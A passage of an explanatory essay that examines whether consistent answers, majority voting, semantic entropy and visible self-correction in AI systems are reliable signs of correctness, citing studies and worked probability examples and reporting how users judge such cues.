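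A harder objection is that people rightly trust experts they can't check. Patients take medicines without reading the trials. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, no researcher can verify every result they rely on. Lean doesn't remove this dependence for most people. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he hasn't studied the proofs himself.

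Defenders of outside checks can reply that trust in experts rests on such checks rather than on how the experts sound. A doctor has passed examinations that other people marked, holds a licence that a regulator can withdraw, and works with colleagues who see how patients fare. The patient checks none of this but benefits from other people's checks, most of them on earlier cases. Such checks can miss errors. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers. But all were minor and correctable, so mathematicians who had relied on the theorem without checking it were right to do so.

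This reply no longer requires each user to check each answer, and it lets AI systems earn trust in a similar way. Closed-book tests such as AA-Omniscience already provide something like a track record. But a record applies only to the kind of question tested, as GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven results on company earnings showed. It also applies to a particular model, and a developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, so past results are a less lasting guide to an assistant than to a doctor with 20 years' experience.

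Accountability differs too. OpenAI's manuscripts list only the company as author, which Friedman calls highly unusual in mathematics. A mathematician who signs a false proof risks their own reputation. OpenAI also has a reputation to protect, and it published a notice of the three withdrawals, but a reader can't tell from the author line who, if anyone, vouched for a particular proof.

If checks on earlier answers can justify trust in a new one, they can also justify relying on a credibility cue. Someone first has to check answers against the ground truth and show that the cue goes with correct ones for that model and that kind of question. Without such a test, a user who had learned to trust Gemma's stated confidence could also trust that of the models Mason and Anand tested, and would do worse than chance at telling those models' true answers from made-up ones.

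## Is a consistent answer more likely to be true?

An answer can be consistent with itself, with the model's other answers to the same question, or with other models' answers. Users mostly see whether an answer is consistent with itself, since an assistant normally shows one answer at a time. Researchers mostly study a model's repeated answers to the same question, because a program can collect and compare thousands of them.

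A contradiction within an answer, or between two answers to the same question, is good evidence of a mistake. Consistency is weaker evidence that an answer is true, because invented details can fit together perfectly, as the made-up dates for the return of Anthropic's models did. How strong that evidence is depends on why the claims agree.

### Coherence and independent witnesses

Philosophers call a set of claims coherent when the claims fit together, and they have long argued about whether coherence is a sign of truth. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour argued that it is. He adapted one of his arguments from C. I. Lewis. Suppose several unreliable witnesses who have never spoken to each other all describe a burglar with the same tattoo. They are very unlikely to have all made up the same detail, so the best explanation is that they saw it. BonJour thought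 the argument worked even if no single witness's report gave any reason to believe it, as long as the witnesses were independent.

Erik Olsson replied in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement between independent reports is evidence only if each report is at least slightly more likely to be given when it is true than when it is false. If five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, their agreement is no evidence for the answer. Independence matters just as much, since five witnesses who repeat the same newspaper story provide about as much evidence as the story alone.

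Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and partly reliable. Bovens and Hartmann still think that coherence can rank some sets of reports. BonJour later gave up his coherence theory.

The sentences in an answer are not independent, because a language model writes each one to follow those before it. Extra details can also make an answer more coherent but less probable. In an example by the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, a detective has strong evidence against a suspect but also a witness who reports seeing him 200 miles away. If the detective adds that the suspect has an identical twin, the evidence fits together, but the account now includes another claim that could be false. An assistant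 might similarly reconcile two sources that give different dates by writing that one is when a change was announced and the other is when it took effect.

Repeated answers from one model are only partly independent, because each is a fresh random draw from the same weights. Asking several times can reveal that the model is guessing, but it can't correct something false that the model has learned. Answers from different models are more independent because the weights differ, but the models can still share errors because developers train them on overlapping text.

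### What five matching answers are worth

Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, and a model that is right 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently and all five answers match, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} = \frac{0.0778}{0.0880} \approx 88\%$$

Now suppose that on half of all questions the model settles on one answer and gives it every time, so that the five answers are really one draw. That draw is still right 60% of the time. Five matching answers are then right with probability

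$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.6^5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.6^5 + 0.4^5)} = \frac{0.339}{0.544} \approx 62\%$$

The five answers always match when the model is repeating itself, but only 9% of the time when it isn't. So 92% of the matches come from questions where the last four answers added no information to the first.

| Number of matching answers | All answers independent | Model repeats one draw on half of questions |
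|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 63% |
| 3 | 77% | 64% |
| 5 | 88% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, ten matching answers are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent answers from such a model would hardly ever all agree, so when ten answers match, the model is almost certainly repeating itself.

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when there are more possible wrong answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and this model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 999 numbers, two independent answers that match are right more than 99.9% of the time. But if most of its wrong answers are the same number, perhaps because it keeps skipping the same step in a calculation, agreement is much weaker evidence.

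### Majority voting and semantic entropy

Majority voting is one of the two main ways developers use repeated answers. The system answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer. This method is also called self-consistency, a term also used for the share of answers that match the most common one. Voting works well if a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next while its correct answers stay the same.

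A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether its consistent answers are more likely to be true. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, taking the majority of five answers raises its accuracy to 68%. But voting changes nothing if the model is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest. On a question where the model has only a 40% chance of being right, taking the majority of five answers lowers that chance to 32%.

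Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows what a developer can learn by asking a model a set of yes-or-no questions with known answers twice each. A majority vote of three answers is certain to beat a single answer if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. For a model that is right 60% of the time, this requires the correlation between being right on the first try and being right on the second to be below about 0.17. Voting may still help above that level, but the results of two tries aren't enough to be certain. Liu also found a case where voting reversed the ranking of two models, because more of the error in the model that was less accurate on a single try was random, and voting could remove it.

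Semantic entropy uses repeated answers as a warning sign. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so "1912" and "It opened in 1912" count as one answer. The usual test is whether each answer implies the other, which a language model can judge. In its simplest form, with $p_c$ as the share of answers in group $c$, semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

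If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Differences in wording can make token probabilities misleading, but they don't distort the entropy, because the method groups answers by meaning.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families on trivia and science questions. They took each model's preferred answer to a question, sampled 15 more, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 meant the same thing.

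On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. This is almost true by definition, since these errors produce no disagreement for the method to detect. Methods that don't count disagreements also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. P(True), which asks the model to judge its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on these errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on the others. Even probes of internal activations were less accurate on self-consistent errors.

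Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models improve, self-consistent errors may make up a growing share of their mistakes, and checking for disagreement between samples would then catch a smaller share.

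Ding measured the problem on harder questions, using 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate course. Most of the evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Each person asked each question 50 times. Ding counted agreement as high if at least 80% of the answers matched:

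| Model, on GPQA | Questions with high agreement | Wrong on all questions | Wrong where agreement was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing first | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did, but were no more accurate. Of its high-agreement answers, 48% were wrong, so a user who trusted only those would have done hardly better than one who trusted them all. Agreement was a better sign of correctness for the smaller model, especially when it reasoned before answering. Across all the models and both sets of questions, agreement correlated with correctness, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

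Some of the agreement on GPQA comes from a model's bias towards certain option letters, which can produce consistent answers without any knowledge of the subject. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions, in which case a correct, consistent answer would be marked as an error.

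High agreement can be so unreliable here because the questions are hard and their wrong options are meant to be tempting. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the same 198 questions 64 times each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively, because a wrong option was the model's most common answer to most of them. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed smaller losses on many.

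The models' internal confidence could not settle these disagreements. Even when Qwen contradicted its own majority answer, it typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next most likely letter. Its reasoning had apparently already committed it to an answer before it wrote the letter.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why a model's repeated answers agree when they are wrong. For each question, they used separate runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent draws with those probabilities. For five newer open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, the simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement. The repeated answers therefore behaved much like independent draws from a distribution that already favoured one wrong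 answer. Taking more samples would show that preference more clearly but wouldn't correct it.

For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 answers came from many people using different prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used one fixed procedure for the open models. The difference may therefore come from how the answers were collected rather than from the models.

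### Results on newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and most of the models that Tan and colleagues and Bahuguna tested are small and even older. Ding ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with 48 GPQA questions and ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 42% of all questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions and 37% of all questions, so agreement was a useful sign of correctness for that model. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few questions.

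*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by changing the questions instead of just repeating them, for example by rewording them, translating them or adding irrelevant text. A model that recognises one wording but doesn't know the fact should give inconsistent answers under such changes. In the results Bahuguna cites for financial questions, the two models answered about nine in ten correctly. On 60% of the questions they got wrong, their answers still agreed at least 80% of the time across changes that kept the meaning the same.

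Those figures imply that about 6 answers in 100 were both consistent and wrong. A user who believed every consistent answer would rarely be misled, but mainly because the models were rarely wrong. More than half of the wrong answers were consistent, so checking for consistency would have missed them.

### What reasoning does to repeated mistakes

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, but GPT-4.1 does so only when asked. Reasoning might make agreement between answers more informative by removing careless mistakes, or less informative by leading every attempt to the same wrong conclusion. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle this, because the two usually also differ in training and size.

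Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, got around the problem with Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. The weights are the same either way. Althoubi asked two of these models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, 1,171 questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, eight times each, and measured how often wrong answers coincide. If $n$ answers to a question are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

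$$C = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are 12 and two are 15. The index is then (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. It would be 1 if all six were the same and 0 if all six were different.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions), with a median rise of 0.13. For the smaller model, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, so the index might have risen because the remaining questions have a tempting wrong answer. But when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it, the index still rose in all nine possible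 comparisons.

This should make voting less effective, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often. A vote risks choosing a wrong answer when fewer than half of the eight answers are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, this happened on 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on the mathematics set voting removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

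Agreement remained a good guide to correctness in these tests. For the two Qwen3 models, with and without reasoning, it had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the 500 mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four sets, slightly higher without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving answers more weight in the vote when other signals, such as token probabilities or length, suggested more confidence. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set significantly improved on plain voting.

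These results look much better for agreement than Ding's. One reason is that wrong answers can differ more in mathematics than on a question with four options. Another is that multiple choice rewards lucky guesses. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on GPQA were guesses, and nothing in the model's output could separate those from knowledge. Even a perfect signal would have had an AUROC of only 0.74 there, compared with 0.61 for agreement.

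### When different models agree

Asking a second model sometimes helps catch repeated mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They used this to improve error detection by having another model read the answer and adding a probe of that model's activations.

Other results show much more overlap in errors. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50–71% of the time, compared with the 27–38% expected from chance and each model's tendency to pick certain letters. There were only 12 to 15 such questions for each Claude model, and the excess for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. Bahuguna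 cites results on financial questions in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent mistakes 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

The 9.6% figure is compatible with the higher ones. Tan and colleagues calculated it as a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the second, larger model got right, and they required the larger model to repeat the same mistake in every sample. Their questions were also open-ended, so there were more possible wrong answers.

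Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. If their errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 87% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option 70% of the time when both are wrong, this falls to 76%. If they also tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 30% of questions instead of 16%, it falls to 70%. The second model's agreement then raises the chance that an answer is right by 10 percentage points, compared with 27 if their errors were unrelated.

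### What people make of consistency

Users react strongly to an answer that contradicts itself. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, gave 604 American adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the responses were right and, independently, half contradicted themselves. One inconsistent response said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that the authorities had completely banned diving there.

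People gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference to how often people agreed with it. They agreed with 71% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, perhaps because some already held the mistaken belief. An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern.

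In this experiment, consistency couldn't help people tell which answers were right, because the researchers had made it equally common in right and wrong answers. People who relied on it weren't being unreasonable, since a contradiction is usually a good reason for doubt and the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory. The result shows that a consistent wrong answer will persuade most people who lack other evidence. Contradictions don't always put people off, since participants still sided with Theta on 62% of the inconsistent responses.

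Participants who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent responses, and they agreed with consistent ones no less often than average. The video seems to have made people more alert to contradictions, but it couldn't help them with wrong answers that were consistent.

Showing several answers at once lets users see disagreements that a single answer hides. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people at a university two versions of GPT-4's output, one with a single answer to a question and one with ten. Their trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the versions, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect, and some people may have trusted the ten-answer version more while others trusted it less.

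The interviews suggest that participants treated consistency as a sign of reliability. One participant who saw a range of answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another, who saw ten similar answers about the density of Jupiter, thought the model might be drawing on a reliable source. A third said that after getting the same main answer repeatedly, "I wouldn't even check Google".

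One participant asked who invented the light bulb and took the differences between the ten answers as a sign of knowledge. This person felt that the answers together offered more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Many people contributed to the light bulb, so answers that name different inventors may complement each other rather than conflict. But a reader who doesn't know the history can't easily tell whether the answers differ because there were several inventors or because some of the names are wrong. Another participant found that variety made advice on work-life balance more trustworthy. That view is easier to defend, since such a question has several good answers.

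The logic puzzle also shows how counting answers can mislead. It described three women and asked which has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest in her family, so it can't be her. Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, so it must be Clarissa. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, so a reader who went with the majority would have been wrong. But several of those eight go on to say that Keira's brother must be younger than her. A reader could have found the mistake by reading any one of these closely, without comparing it with other answers.

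### When agreement helps

Repeated answers are most useful for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each by searching a small set of documents. Each question required facts from more than one document. Mehta then compared a single run, a vote of three, and a rule that gives an answer only when three runs agree:

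| Model | Right, one run | Right, vote of three | Right, when all three agree | Questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly helped, probably because an early mistake in a search leads to the same wrong answer each time. Answering only when all three runs agreed helped three of the four models a good deal, but left about 40–45% of questions unanswered. It barely helped Gemini, whose mistakes were easier to spot from how it searched. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time when it followed at most two different sequences of steps over the ten runs, but only 41.2% of the time when it followed four or more.

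Much of this signal reflects the difficulty of the question. Once Mehta took difficulty into account, the link between consistency and correctness weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude. This matters to researchers studying what causes mistakes, but less to users, who often can't tell how hard a question is for the model and can learn something about it from the disagreement. The model's stated confidence was a worse predictor of correctness than agreement between runs, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 compared with 0.65 to 0.74.

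Consistency is a less reliable guide for choosing between models. In Mehta's test, the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the most accurate, but in Ding's data GPT-4.1 was more consistent than its smaller version without being more accurate. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, follow an instruction and then judge whether their output met it. For example, a model might have to rewrite a question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then answer the rewritten question. The most consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that physicians had identified in medical answers. This link is based on only ten models and one set of medical cases and may have another cause, but it is a reason not to substitute consistency for a test of accuracy.

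Agreement between answers can make a check less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose an error would cost $400 and a user asks GPT-5 a question like Mehta's. A single answer is right about 80% of the time, and a check that would catch an error is worth up to about $82. If three answers agree, the check is worth up to about $48. If they don't, Mehta's figures imply that a single answer is right about 69% of the time, and the check is worth up to about $124. A five-minute look at the original document would usually be worthwhile in all three cases.

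## Does self-critique show that an answer has been checked?

An assistant that writes "Let me double-check that" may then compare its answer with a document, a calculation or a web search, or it may only reread what it has written. The wording can be the same in both cases. The assistant that changed its date for the return of Anthropic's models from June 19 to June 24, for example, did so without consulting anything.

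Rereading can catch a mistake when everything needed to find it is on the page, as when someone rereads a sum and notices a digit they forgot to carry. But it can't supply the date of an event that the model has no information about. Many answers fall between these cases because they depend on facts that the model has stored but failed to recall. A second look may recover such a fact, much as reasoning did for the models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

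### Early attempts at self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied rereading without any outside help, which they call intrinsic self-correction. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in view, for up to two rounds. They used school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense:

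| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model did worse after reviewing its answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell by about half, probably because the wrong options are also somewhat plausible and being asked for a review made the model more likely to pick another one.

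An accurate model has more to lose from a review. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the share of those that the review spoils, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)f - ab$$

so a review helps only if *f* is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times *b*. For Llama 2 on the mathematics problems, *f* had to be at least 1.6 times *b*. For GPT-4 it had to be 21 times *b*, because there were 21 right answers to spoil for every wrong one to fix.

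Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, and guessing at random among the remaining ones after each wrong answer would have raised accuracy to about 88% in two rounds. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from the model being told which answers were wrong.

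Other gains from self-critique came from poor first instructions. In one writing task, the request for a review explained the task more fully than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8% and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%. They also had copies of a model criticise each other's answers to mathematics problems. With nine responses per question, this debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote scored 88.2%.

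### What models trained to reason can do

These results came from models that developers had not trained to reason at length before answering. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, looked into why such models fail to correct themselves. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop when the error is the model's own:

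$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is its own instead of a user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models left many of their own errors uncorrected, even though they could correct the same errors when a user made them.

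Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The blind spot probably comes from training data. In most of the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 of them, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

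"Wait" can therefore sometimes start a real correction without any new information. But every reply in this test contained a planted error, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Planted errors may also be easier to fix than natural ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them.

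In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much rechecking achieves in eight reasoning models. They collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning on mathematics problems from each model, found where the model first reached an answer in each piece, and examined the rechecks that followed. More than 90% of these rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

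A perfect checker would also confirm every right answer, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that the rechecks were useless. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means rechecking removed about one mistake in six. The analysis also leaves out corrections the model made before giving its first answer, when much of the useful checking may happen.

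The amount of visible rechecking is a poor guide to how carefully a model worked on a hard question. Kang and colleagues found that the models they tested rechecked more on easier problems. Training on examples with more rechecking made two small models about four points more accurate, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1. When the model checked its work after giving an answer, it corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reach the right final answer without visible self-critique, even though their written reasoning contains an uncorrected error. A reader who relies on the visible text can therefore credit a model with a correction it didn't make or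 miss one it did.

More capable models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models fix their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are harder to correct. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors don't become rarer in larger models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but add little for models that already reason at length. This may be partly because these models have already made the corrections they can.

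A model's explanation of its mistake isn't good evidence of what caused it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared models' explanations of their own errors with the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations don't always match. A model that says "I misread the date" may have come up with that plausible explanation only when asked what went wrong.

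### When a review brings in new evidence

A model can do much better when it has something to check its answer against. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models used a tool to test whether the web links in their answers worked, then revised the answers. Only 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's revised answers were dead. The model could not have identified dead links just by rereading them, because an invented address can look exactly like a real one.

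A tool helps only if the model acts on the result. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, ran the same check but repeatedly proposed links that the tool had already flagged. In the end, 7.5% of its links were dead, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A user told only that both models had checked their links would have had no reason to trust one more than the other. The tool checked only whether a page existed, not whether it supported the claim.

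Reasoning can also help a reviewer catch more problems without raising more false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge citations with and without reasoning. On the hard cases, the share it correctly flagged rose from 64.0% without reasoning to 82.0% with it, while false positives stayed at about 14%.

### Trust after a visible correction

People may trust a chatbot more for correcting itself even when it has checked nothing. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and shared its taste for Italian food. During the conversation, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, people received a correction from a web page, from Drew itself or from a second chatbot called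 Dr. Kerry. At the end, they rated Drew on scales from 1 to 7:

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief in the false statement | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections reduced the false belief about equally, and the differences between them were well within chance. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated it about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise. (The reported tests correspond to 102 participants rather than 120.)

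The researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. In all three groups, Drew had the same knowledge and had checked nothing, so the extra trust reflects no difference in knowledge. One participant concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources", although Drew had done neither.

Outside the experiment, it would often be sensible to trust a chatbot more because it corrects itself. If two systems make the same errors, the one that reliably catches its own deserves more trust. But users usually can't tell whether a correction came from a new source or a second guess. The corrections in this study were also true, so Sen and Lee did not test what happens when a chatbot replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as GPT-3.5 often did on the common-sense questions.

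The experiment doesn't quite establish that self-correction preserved trust, either. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only at the end, and no group talked to a Drew that made no mistakes. The ratings show that trust was higher after self-correction than after an outside correction, but not how it had changed during the experiment. It might even have risen. Sen and Lee cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none.

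People's feelings about Drew also affected how they responded to its correction. Among those who heard the correction from Drew, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero when the correction came from elsewhere. An hour of friendly conversation might make people more willing to accept whatever a chatbot says next, even though it gives the chatbot no new information about spinach.

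### Whether reasoning traces inform or only persuade

Many assistants now show some of the reasoning behind an answer, including any doubts and rechecks. In the study by Palod and colleagues, high-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong.

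The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, although the reported counts imply 24 in two of them. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the full text the model wrote before answering, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. A fourth group saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw a two-sided explanation of why it might be right or wrong.

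Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (*d′*) and bias (*c*) can test this, since pure persuasion should leave *d′* unchanged and make *c* more negative. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
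|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The figures don't support the claim about traces. People who saw a full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but about the same share of wrong ones. Their *d′* was the highest of the five groups, though hardly different from that of the two-sided group. Both groups judged correctly 60.4% of the time, compared with a reported 53.8% for people who saw only the answer, although the acceptance rates imply 53.1%. False trust was also lower with every kind of explanation (41–44%) than with the answer alone (47%).

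Traces did make people more willing to say "correct", as the more negative *c* shows, so they seem to have both informed and persuaded people. The two-sided explanation raised sensitivity about as much as traces did, but without this shift. The claim of persuasion best fits the one-sided argument, since people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers. After allowing for differences between people and questions, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided argument as with a two-sided explanation.

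All of these comparisons are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. If the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the gain in *d′* from a full trace runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so there may be no gain. The interval for the two-sided explanation is almost the same. Palod and colleagues report a significant gain in accuracy for the two-sided explanation in a regression, but the interval from their simpler comparison, −2.6 to 17.0 percentage points, includes zero. The regression didn't directly compare traces with the answer alone.

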